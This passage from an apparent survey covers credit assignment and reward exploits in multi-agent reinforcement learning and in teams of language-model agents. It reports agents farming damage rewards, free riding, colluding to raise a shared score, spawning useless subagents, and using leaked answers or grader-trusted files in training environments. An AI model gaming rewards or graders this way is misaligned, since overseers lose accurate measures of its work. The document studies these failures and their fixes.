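How easily agents can learn from difference rewards depends on the task. In the sum of 1s and −1s, the subtraction removes the teammates' noise completely, but it slows learning in the crate game. If robot 2 lifts half the time, robot 1's difference reward for lifting varies between 15 and −7, and robot 1 needs nearly twice as many trials to tell lifting from waiting as it would with the plain team reward. No subtraction can remove this variation, because the value of lifting depends on whether robot 2 lifts too.

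Computing a difference reward also requires knowing what the team would have earned under the default action. Sunehag and colleagues say difference rewards have high learnability, but object that computing them requires the state of the whole system. An estimate of the team's reward under the default action can be used instead. Its errors are harmless if they depend only on the other agents' actions, because they then change the rewards for lifting and for waiting by the same amount. Errors that vary with the agent's own action can reverse which action it prefers.

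In longer tasks, an agent can also raise its difference reward by making itself indispensable without helping the team, even when every estimate is exact. Suppose two robots earn 10 together, and robot 2 could earn 6 alone by using a ramp. Robot 1's difference reward is then 4. If robot 1 first blocks the ramp, robot 2 would earn nothing alone, so robot 1's difference reward for the final step rises to 10, although the team still earns 10. Comparing the whole episode with one in which robot 1 is idle from the start keeps its difference reward at 4, but this comparison is harder to compute.

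### Estimating who contributed

Counterfactual baselines replace the default action with the agent's average behaviour. The best-known version is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from 2018. A network called the critic learns to predict the team's total reward from the joint action. Holding the other agents' actions fixed, COMA takes the predicted value of the agent's action and subtracts the average value of all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each. If robot 2 lifts and robot 1 chooses at random, the average is 2.5, so robot 1 scores +7.5 for lifting and −7.5 for waiting.

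The baseline is the same for every action, so errors in it alone do not change the average direction of learning. But the value of the chosen action also comes from the critic. Suppose the robots fumbled their first few joint lifts and the critic values lifting together at −8 instead of 10. The average becomes −6.5, so lifting scores −1.5 and waiting scores +1.5. The robot learns to leave its partner lifting alone, which makes joint lifts rarer and leaves fewer chances to correct the critic's estimate.

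In cooperative game theory, an agent's Shapley credit is the average amount it adds when it joins the team effort, taken over every order in which the agents could join. The first robot to lift takes the team's reward from 2 to −5, adding −7, and the second takes it to 10, adding 15. Each robot goes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets the average, 4. Together they get 8, which is the team's gain over both waiting. Using these credits as rewards brings back the balanced budget and so weakens the incentive, though many people would call the division fair.

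If the designer uses these credits as rewards, robot 1 gains from lifting at the rate 4q − 7(1 − q), or 11q − 7. The tipping point doubles from about 32% to about 64%, and robots that start out equally likely to lift or wait now learn to wait. Shapley credit can also reward an agent for lowering the team's total. Suppose either robot alone would earn 10, but using both adds wear that lowers the total to 9. The second robot's Shapley credit is the average of 10 and −1, so it gets 4.5 for joining in, whereas its difference reward would be −1.

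Those problems arise even with perfect information. The number of possible groups doubles with every added agent and passes a million at 20 agents, so in practice learning methods sample groups and use a model to estimate the value of combinations that the team may never have tried. Methods use Shapley values in different ways, and not all of them use the credits directly as rewards.

Value decomposition trains agents on the team's reward without first working out who contributed. Sunehag and colleagues train a value network for each agent so that the sum of the networks' outputs predicts the team's total reward. After training, each agent picks the action to which its own network gives the highest value. This works if those separate choices together make the best joint action. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes this condition as an assumption shared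 by this method and two successors, QMIX and QTRAN. In experiments by Sunehag and colleagues, teams trained with value decomposition did better than both fully centralised and fully independent learners.

A sum cannot represent the crate game, however, because the value of lifting depends on what the partner does. At best, it can rate each action by its average value over the actions the partner has been taking. That is enough if the robots start by lifting half the time. But when they lift 30% of the time, lifting averages −0.5 and waiting −0.1, so each network rates waiting higher and the team ends up with only 2. QMIX can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways than a sum, but it requires that a higher value for one agent never lowers the total. It therefore cannot represent this game either, since lifting would have to be always better than waiting or always worse, whatever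 the partner did.

Kapoor and colleagues train a network to spread one final reward over time steps and agents. They prove that if the redistribution has a suitable form, it is equivalent to potential-based shaping and so leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof does not guarantee that the share assigned to each agent at each step is accurate.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

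Many language-model teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO runs the same task several times, scores each attempt, and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes the messages in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. In the basic version, every message in an attempt gets the same adjustment, even an empty one.

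Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps of a mathematics problem. The reasoning agent often wrote nothing or summarised what the planner had said. The experimenters measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

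Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. The difference is three problems, too few to show that laziness did harm. The comparison with a single agent is stronger evidence. Across seven benchmarks, the trained 7-billion-parameter ReMA team averaged 52.0%, while one agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If two attempts are equally successful, one with two turns and one with four, each turn gets half of the update in the short attempt and a quarter in the long one. Training therefore favours finishing quickly, and an agent can help the team do that by writing nothing. When both attempts fail, the formula penalises each turn of the short attempt more, because it divides the penalty by two rather than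 four, although the paper says shorter attempts are penalised less. The bias towards short attempts should therefore be strongest when most attempts succeed.

Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds a reward for influence. To measure influence, it groups similar messages from different attempts, estimates how much each message affected the next one, and averages the estimates within each group. The paper calls this "Shapley-inspired", although it averages over similar messages rather than groups of agents. Another reward teaches the reasoning agent when to discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter team averaged 58.4%. A 14-billion-parameter team averaged 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for a single 14-billion-parameter agent.

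Both changes seem to matter. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, the full method solved 25. Restoring the division by turns cut that to 22, and dropping the influence reward cut it to 21. These are small differences on a small test, but the scores fell on the other three benchmarks too. Influence is still a risky stand-in for contribution, because a confident wrong answer that the other agent copies has a lot of influence, and only the reward for the final answer counts against it.

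Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied a related failure in which a team stops using one of its members. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. These statistics can be a poor fit for an agent that acts in only some of the attempts. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed and earn 1, and the tenth earns 0. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a success counts as +0.33 and the failure as −3. If a search agent acted once in a success and once in the failure, the update discouraging what it did in the failure is nine times as large as the update encouraging what it did in the success. Dr. MAS uses each agent's own average and standard deviation, which are both 0.5 here, so the two updates become +1 and −1.

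The clearest test was a question-answering team of three. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. Feng and colleagues trained the team with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. MAS, either sharing one model among the agents or giving each its own. The scores are average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question:

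| Models | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the last row, the team trained with GRPO learned never to call the search agent. Feng and colleagues blame this on unusually large updates. Using only each agent's own average raised the score from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%.

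The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is relative, and about three quarters of it comes from that one row. The other search results improved by 1 to 2.4 percentage points. On mathematics, where a solver and a verifier worked together, the gain was 2.2 to 4.5 points. A single 7-billion-parameter agent scored 42.1% on the search benchmarks, so most of the 15.8-point gain in the last row recovers performance that was lost in training.

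Dr. MAS does not estimate contributions. Every agent in an attempt still learns from the same final reward, so an idle agent gets credit when the attempt succeeds. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they leave unsolved. Little work addresses it at the level of single messages. Of the 84 works catalogued by Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only one explicitly estimates what would have happened without a given message. Other teams train without individual credit, as Avalon-M1 does, or combine a team reward with rewards for each role. "Shared rewards for teams of language models" covers both approaches.

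## Reward exploits in cooperative games

Dividing credit well doesn't help if the team reward measures the wrong thing. Games are useful for studying this problem because researchers can compare the reward the agents collected with an outcome that is easy to check, such as whether they won.

When a team collects plenty of reward without doing what its designer wanted, the fault may lie in the reward or in the simulator. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and distinguish these faults by the fix each needs, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. The designer has to rewrite a flawed reward, or change the environment if the simulator allows something they thought impossible. A team can also do badly because its members fail to coordinate, even when the reward and simulator are sound.

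### StarCraft agents that let the enemy recover

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned small battles in the video game StarCraft II into a benchmark known as SMAC. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible. The default team reward at each step is

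R = damage dealt + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the team wins

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same values seven years later.

Most of the reward in SMAC is for damage. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a battle in which the agents control three Stalkers against five enemy Zealots. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so a winning team earns 750 points for damage (5 × 150), 50 for kills (5 × 10) and 200 for the win, a total of 1,000. SMAC then rescales the reward so that this total becomes 20, as *SMAClite* (2023) explains. A team that killed four Zealots and left the fifth with one point of health would lose the battle but still earn 789 points, or 15.8 after rescaling.

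Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of how far apart reward and win rate can be. They took teams trained with QMIX and slightly disturbed what the agents observed. On a map with eleven Marines on each side, a team that had won every test battle and scored the full 20 now won none of 32, yet it still averaged 9.76. On a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the team won 3 of 32 battles and killed only 1.7 of the five enemies on average, but it collected 11.85. (They also flipped the signs of rewards during training, an attack covered in "Changing rewards while a team is learning".)

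Those teams tried to win and failed, while other teams learned to exploit the reward. Zealots and Stalkers are Protoss units, whose shields regenerate if they go undamaged for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to leave Protoss enemies alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and then damage them again. This let them keep collecting reward for damage, much like the soccer player who kept touching the ball.

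In the battle against five Zealots, the enemy's shields hold 250 points in total. Stripping them a second time earns another 250 points, more than the bonus for winning. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* reports that the training software released with SMAC made this problem worse by taking the absolute value of the reward. If all five shields recover while the team holds its fire, the enemy gains 250 points and the team should lose as many, but the absolute value turns that loss into a gain. One full cycle of recovery and stripping then earns 500 points, or 10 after rescaling, so a team that completed one cycle and went on to win would finish with 30 on a scale with an intended maximum of 20.

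A score above 20 is a good reason to watch a replay, though it doesn't prove that the team is farming shields. Stalkers can beat Zealots only by shooting and retreating over at least 100 time steps, which may give the Zealots' shields time to recover even when the team is trying to win. Samvelyan's account gives no win rates, so the size of the original gap is unknown.

The 2026 fix keeps the minus sign. The team then loses 250 points when the enemy recovers and regains them in the second round of damage, so the cycle gains nothing. This works for the same reason as potential-based shaping, because the signed damage is a difference in potential, where the potential is minus the enemy's remaining health and shields. With the discount factor of 0.99 commonly used in SMAC experiments, each extra cycle slightly lowers the team's return, because the penalty comes before the gain. However, the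 team that leaves one Zealot barely alive still gets its 789 points.

SMAX, a newer and faster reimplementation of the task, by default rewards damage as a fraction of the enemies' health and adds 1 for a win. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares this default with one reward that replaces the damage term with a bonus for each kill and another that depends only on the final result. With five enemies and a win bonus of 1, each kill adds 0.2. The kill bonus is much harder to collect repeatedly than the damage reward, because agents can earn it only once for each enemy that stays dead.

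### Winning in ways the designer did not expect

SMAC has always offered a simpler reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With this reward, agents gain nothing from farming shields, but it still depends on the simulator running the game as intended. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments without shaping, rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the agents' behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's own computer player, which was good at fighting, then took over the team.

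The reward was correct here, so checking the win rate would not have revealed the fault, and the designers had to look at the behaviour itself. They fixed it by changing the rules at the boundary so that the computer player no longer stepped in. A penalty for giving up control might also have worked, which is one reason reward flaws are hard to distinguish from simulator flaws.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2020, produced a series of simulator exploits. Two teams play in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. After a head start for the hiders, each hider receives 1 at every step when no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. These rewards reasonably reflect the rules of hide-and-seek, and all members of a team receive the same reward.

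In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge. Hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever, so the seekers never saw them and the hiders always won. The developers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far outside them. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

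Whether these exploits count as failures depends on the intended objective. The hiders stayed hidden, but the developers wanted strategies that a person might try without exploiting errors in the physics, and no part of the reward measured that. The developers recognised the exploits by watching, so there is no measure of how far the behaviour departed from what they wanted. A simulator flaw matters most when the team is meant to work outside the simulator, where a strategy such as surfing on boxes would be of little use.

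### Collusion for a shared score

PAIRED, a method from 2020, shows how a shared reward can encourage collusion. A generator creates practice levels for two game-playing agents, the antagonist and the protagonist. The generator and the antagonist try to increase the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, while the protagonist tries to reduce it. The generator is meant to find levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist finds hard, so that the protagonist can learn from them.

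Dharna and colleagues report that the developers applied this to a simulated robot, with the generator choosing forces that disturbed its movements. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents and pushed the protagonist much harder, which can raise the shared reward. For example, equal disturbances might give the antagonist 60 points and the protagonist 50, for a shared reward of 10, the difference between their scores. If the generator spared the antagonist and knocked the protagonist over, they might score 90 and 5. The shared reward would rise to 85, but the protagonist would have learned very little.

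Training in this setting did not work, and the developers never fully established how the generator recognised its partner. The two agents may have started visiting different states, which would have let the generator tell them apart. Requiring the generator to choose its disturbances before either agent moves, and applying the same ones to both, would prevent this, but the disturbances could then no longer respond to what the robot does.

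### Cooking bonuses and how to limit them

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen whose layout determines how much they need each other. The team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. The default reward also gives individual cooks bonus points: 3 for adding an ingredient to a pot, 3 for fetching a dish that the team needs, and 5 for taking the finished soup out of the pot. A soup with three ingredients therefore earns 17 bonus points before anyone delivers it.

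JaxMARL, the software library that many of these experiments use, reduces the weight of the Overcooked bonuses to zero during training in its reference setup. This limits the harm a bad bonus can do. A soup left on the counter is worth 17 points at full weight, but nothing once the weight reaches zero. The bonuses help the cooks learn the early steps and then stop affecting what the team is trying to maximise. Habits from early training can still persist if the agents no longer explore enough to replace them.

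In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) kept the bonuses constant and measured the trained teams only on deliveries. He reports no farming of the bonuses, but in a layout called Bottleneck, one team left the second pot empty throughout eight recorded episodes of 400 steps each. A new reward added guidance on where ingredients were needed and partly shared the credit for production. The cooks then used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. Urgun changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

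Another way to limit a bonus is to give it only once. Google Research Football, a simulated soccer benchmark from 2019, gives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Its optional checkpoint reward adds 0.1 the first time in an episode that the team has the ball in each of ten regions on the way to the opponent's goal, so moving the ball back and forth earns nothing more. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it missed, so it loses no reward by scoring from a distance.

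A designer must also decide how widely to share such bonuses. In Overcooked the bonus for an ingredient goes to one cook. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used an adjustable weight called team spirit. If agent i earns ρᵢ individually and the average over the team is ρ̄, the agent learns from

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. At τ = 0 each agent keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Suppose an agent can take an action that earns it 3 points and costs its teammates 10 in total. The team average changes by −7/5, or −1.4, so the agent's reward changes by 3 − 4.4τ. It gains from the selfish action until τ passes about 0.68. OpenAI raised τ during training, because agents find their own rewards easier to learn from at first.

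Team spirit (τ) changes who receives a reward without changing the total. If one agent earns 10 points by exploiting a faulty bonus, the five agents' rewards from it add up to 10 points at any value of τ. A high value can spread the exploit, since the other four agents are also rewarded for helping with it.

### Rewards written by a language model

Urgun's main experiment tests whether a language model can write the shaping terms. The model, gpt-6.1-sol, reads the environment's code, examines recordings of trained teams and writes a reward as a program. It can test a draft by training a team on it. Each search produces six candidates, and a fixed rule picks the one that most improves the task reward over the default on three practice scenarios. The experimenter then freezes the program and uses it to train new teams on scenarios the model has not seen.

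The selection rule offers some protection against reward hacking. A draft that let agents collect large bonuses without winning would score badly, because the comparison ignores the draft's own bonuses. The rule does not protect against simulator flaws, because it still counts wins that a team gets by leaving the battlefield.

One draft reward for a battle of five Marines against six shows why testing is needed. The team trained on it won only 22 of 256 battles. After reviewing recordings in which units missed chances to fire, the model removed a penalty applied to each unit individually for failing to survive. It kept a shared version of that penalty and rewrote several other terms. The team trained on the revised draft won 238 of 256. The individual penalty may have taught the units to hide, but the other changes could also explain the improvement, and each draft had only one training run.

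Urgun compared the final reward with two simpler ways of using a language model. One gave the model standard reports on training, and the other, modelled on an earlier system called Eureka, asked it to refine the best previous reward. The table shows average win rates over ten training runs on two unseen SMAX scenarios:

| Reward | 10 Marines against 11 | 10 random units a side |
|---|---|---|
| SMAX default | 27.3% | 74.6% |
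| Eureka-style refinement | 87.6% | 70.8% |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% |

All three generated rewards did far better than the default when the team was outnumbered, but the Eureka-style reward did worse than the default in the other scenario. A reward that helps in one scenario can therefore hurt in another. GARDEN's lead over the other two methods is less certain, because Urgun ran each search only once and GARDEN used 155 calls to the model while the others used 18.

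In Overcooked, the generated reward increased deliveries by 58.2% and 52.5% on two unseen layouts, compared with default bonuses at constant weight. A baseline that phased out the bonuses, as JaxMARL's does, might have done better.

### A sound reward and a poor result

In the Climb Game mentioned earlier, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier published in 1998 as the climbing game, a team can end up with a poor result even though the reward is exactly right and the simulator has no loopholes. Both agents receive the number in the table:

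| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While agent 2 explores at random, agent 1 sees only the average reward for each action. Its average is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, for A, about −5.7 for B and about 1.7 for C. Agent 2's averages for the same actions are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move to C, where they earn 5.

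Agent 1 switches to B first, because B earns 6 when its partner picks C. Agent 2 then switches to B as well, which raises the reward to 7. An agent that then tries A on its own gets −30.

If agent 2 picks A with probability p and divides the rest equally between B and C, A is worth 26p − 15 to agent 1 and C is worth 2.5(1 − p). A is worth more than C only when p is above about 61%, so neither agent has reason to settle on A until the other mostly picks it. The team reward already ranks the outcomes correctly, so a designer who took the 7 for a reward exploit would misdiagnose the problem.

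Value decomposition can fail in a similar way. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a game in which both agents earn 8 if they both choose the first action, and −12 if only one of them does. They earn 3 if both choose the second, 5 if both choose the third, and 0 if one chooses the second and the other the third. QMIX cannot represent this table exactly, so it learns the closest approximation. If training samples all nine combinations equally, the best approximation that ranks the 8 highest has a mean squared error of 45.6. One that ranks the 5 highest has an error of 36.2, so QMIX learns to choose the third action for both agents, and they earn 5 instead of 8.

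The paper's remedy is to choose joint actions in several rounds. After the first round settles on a joint action with a payoff of 5, the next round assigns the lowest value to every joint action that doesn't improve on it. Only the joint action with a payoff of 8 keeps a higher value, and QMIX can represent the resulting table. In a predator-prey task, the share of final decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% to nearly 50% as the penalty for a failed capture grew. In SMAC, that share stayed around 20%, and the extra rounds made little difference to performance.

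SMAC is easier because so much of its reward is for damage. One agent's poor choice usually reduces the team's damage slightly and seldom loses the battle, so the reward doesn't drop steeply next to the best joint action. The large reward for damage that encouraged agents to farm shields also makes it easier for the team to coordinate.

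## Shared rewards for teams of language models

Teams of language models can farm bonuses too, including those meant to make them work together.

In a typical team of language-model agents, a lead agent divides up the task and assigns the parts. Other agents carry them out, often with tools such as web search or a code editor, and report back. The lead agent combines their work into a result, which a grader scores. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another language model that marks the work against a list of criteria. Training usually uses GRPO or a similar method that compares several attempts at the same task. The developers must also decide which agents learn from the score and whether to add anything to it.

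### A bonus for working in parallel

The company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as a lead agent that starts subagents and gives each of them a subtask. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the lead agent's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf scores the result of the task, r_parallel rewards the lead agent for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

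The parallel bonus is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the lead agent does everything itself. A lead agent that delegates badly at first may get more reward by working alone, so it stops delegating before it improves. The two robots can get stuck waiting for a similar reason.

A lead agent could exploit the bonus by starting subagents it doesn't need. Moonshot doesn't give the weights, but suppose a correct result earns 1 and each subagent adds 0.02. A lead agent that divides the work sensibly among five subagents and succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. One that starts 50 subagents with nothing useful to do and succeeds only 20% of the time averages 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and treats it as reward hacking.

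The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to stop this, but it discourages only impossible subtasks, so a lead agent can still gain from pointless ones that are easy to finish. Suppose the bonus equals the share of subtasks completed. If the sensible lead agent's subagents all finish, its average rises to 1.7. The other lead agent gets 1.3 if only a tenth of its 50 useless subtasks finish, but it could average 2.2 by making them so easy that all of them finish.

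Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero over training. Once they reach zero, the sensible lead agent in the example earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.2. The bonuses get the lead agent to try delegating early on, and by the end only the task result affects the reward. JaxMARL phases out its cooking bonuses for the same purpose.

Moonshot also limits the time an attempt may take, measured in what it calls critical steps. The count for each stage of the work is the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the lead agent takes one step and three subagents take 8, 12 and 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 10 steps reduces the count to 13, because the slowest subagent now takes 12. Starting thirty extra one-step subtasks instead leaves it at 21. Useless subtasks therefore neither reduce nor increase the measured time, so the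 lead agent could keep starting too many subagents after the bonus that encouraged this ends.

*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as lead agents, gives some reason to look for such a habit. It compares the average number of subagents running at once with the time saved by running them in parallel. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. These models differ in many other ways, so the results don't show that Moonshot's bonus caused the surplus. A lead agent that divides work unevenly would also save little time, even with many subagents.

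Moonshot trained only the lead agent and kept the subagents' weights fixed, partly to avoid the credit assignment problem. The lead agent receives the subagents' replies as information. Fixed weights prevent the subagents from learning to be lazy, but also from learning to be better teammates.

Moonshot's announcement of the model gives a limit of 100 subagents and reports that on broad search tasks the team needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance. Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training. It is unclear how much the bonuses contributed, because Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. Zhang, whose survey uses this reward as its main example, notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed enough about its data, training settings and comparisons for others to reproduce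 the result. Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speed-up, but Moonshot describes it as a reward for starting subagents, which is much easier to collect without doing anything useful.

### Five failures and the evidence for them

Zhang's survey looks at what it calls orchestration traces, records of how a team starts agents, assigns work, exchanges messages, uses tools and decides to stop. It lists five ways in which teams exploit their rewards. Zhang writes that others have reported all five and directly measured "at least two", but doesn't identify the two. The evidence is uneven:

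| Failure | Reward that encourages it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useless parallel work | A bonus for starting subagents | Moonshot describes it but gives no figures |
| Free riding | The same team reward for everyone | Measured in ReMA |
| Padded messages | Scores for individual messages | Zhang reports it in debate-style teams, without figures |
| Needless tool calls | A reward for each successful call | Argued from the form of the reward |
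| Graders drifting with agents | Scores from a closely related model | Mostly argued, though tests exist that could detect it |

The evidence is strongest for free riding, and it comes from the lazy agent in ReMA, described under "Free riding and the division of credit". Even in that case, the shared reward wasn't the only cause.

Agents can raise their reward by padding their messages when a grader gives partial credit for messages and longer ones tend to score higher. One remedy is to reward a debate for how it is resolved rather than for how much the agents write. Agents can also raise their reward with needless tool calls. If each successful search earns 0.05, twenty redundant searches earn as much as a correct answer worth 1. Some developers make the tool reward depend on the final result, so searches in a failed attempt earn nothing. But if the reward still increases with the number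 of calls, an agent with the right answer has a reason to keep searching.

Drift is harder to detect. If the grader and the agents come from the same family of models, they may make the same errors in judging answers, and training then reinforces those errors in the agents, so scores rise without the work improving. Most of the remedies Zhang found can reveal this problem but not prevent it. CriticLean is an exception. It trains a critic against Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Moonshot uses several sets of marking criteria for its model-based graders to keep Kimi K2.5 from adapting to just one.

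Zhang suspects that adding more terms to a reward creates more ways to exploit it. If a team earns points for its result, intermediate steps, tool calls and a judge's opinion, only the points for the result are tied to the right answer. Reported gains have tended to be smaller for methods with many extra terms than for simpler ones, but the methods used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang presents the idea only as a hypothesis.

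### Mixing team and role rewards

Another approach is to train every agent and add a reward for its particular job. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, give agent i the reward

rᵢ = α r_team + rᵢ_local

where α sets the weight of the team reward. In their programming team, one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the code passes. The coder's local reward is also its code's pass rate, while the tester's is the share of its own tests that a correct reference program passes.

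The tester's local reward depends on whether its tests are valid, not whether they are useful. Suppose demanding tests help the coder reach a pass rate of 60%, but the reference program passes only 80% of them because some are wrong. With α = 1, the tester earns 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Trivial tests might leave the coder at 50%, but the reference program would pass them all, so the tester would earn 1.5. The demanding tests would earn more only if α were above 2. Zhao and colleagues used α = 1 without tuning it, so their results don't show which value works best.

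Their training method also needs a fair way to compare messages. After the first turn, two attempts at the same task contain different code and tests, so an agent's next message may score higher only because it had a better starting point. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each agent write four alternative messages from the same prompt at every turn. The agent learns from the differences in their rewards, and the team continues with the highest-scoring message. (Dr. MAS, by contrast, changes only how it averages and scales the rewards.) A faulty role reward would therefore harm both agents. If trivial tests scored highest, the tester would learn to write them, and the coder would have to work with them in the next turn.

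On planning tasks, teams trained this way solved 96.0–99.5%, while single agents trained with GRPO solved 14.0–47.0%. The average gains were 3.87–7.62 percentage points in coding and 9.0–17.93 in mathematics. These differences are large, but the comparison changes the number of agents, the reward and how messages are sampled at the same time. Dividing the work helped even without training, since prompted teams also did better than a single prompted agent.

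### One score for up to nine agents

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent, called the CEO, and up to eight specialists without trying to separate their contributions. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, but they have different instructions and see different information. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read the others' work. The CEO decides which specialists to hire.

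The training program makes 16 attempts at each task, adds up all the agents' rewards in each attempt, and compares the totals. As in basic GRPO, this gives the same advantage to every word the agents wrote in an attempt.

A deadline encourages the agents to work in parallel. The team keeps the reward it has earned when time runs out, so working in parallel increases the reward if it gets more done. Finishing early earns nothing extra. The time limit started at two hours and rose to just over five by the end of training.

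Zarov and colleagues did add penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the task allows. If there are places for eight and the penalty is 0.05 per empty place, a CEO that hires three loses 0.25. Like Moonshot's parallel bonus, this rewards the presence of agents rather than their work, so hiring five more specialists who do nothing would avoid the penalty. In some tasks a team can lose points, so doing nothing, which earns 0, beats a failed attempt. For several of these tasks, the developers left zero-reward attempts out of training so that the agents wouldn't learn to do nothing.

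Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a team with eight specialists averaged 3.6 percentage points more than the same model working alone. Scores on a set of difficult mathematical proofs increased from 23.8% to 39.0%, but teams did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain. The team had a clearer advantage in speed. The developers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

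The results leave it unclear whether specialists were free riding. Across the longer training tasks, the amount of code written grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists would write about 2.3 times as much code as one. Free riding could produce this pattern, but so could tasks that need a fixed amount of code. When Zarov and colleagues separated the tasks, the exponent was 0.66 for open-ended ones and 0.31 for those with a fixed specification, which suggests that the type of task explains at least part of the pattern. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose during training, from about 10% to nearly 60%.

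### Exploits found during training

Avalon-M1 trained in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. They looked for signs that agents had seen the answers and for unusually common scores, and they examined what the best three sessions in each environment had really produced. Over the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Their main classes of exploits and exploitable rewards were:

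| Type | What went wrong | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages revealed answers, marking criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Constant answers | The same response every time earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that agents should have built from scratch relied on existing software | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | Agents could still find a finished solution, or the grader trusted files that they could change | 14 |
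| Poorly designed rewards | Rewards rose with the number of tool calls, or passive play did as well as active play | 11 |
| Answer tables | A program stored the outputs for public test cases | 2 |

A repository can appear in more than one row, and many of the 305 fixes dealt with ordinary faults rather than exploits. In 34 repositories, for example, the grader gave wrong scores or the task was broken. When a grader wrongly gives a zero, the team learns to avoid whatever it was doing, much as if an attacker had lowered the reward.

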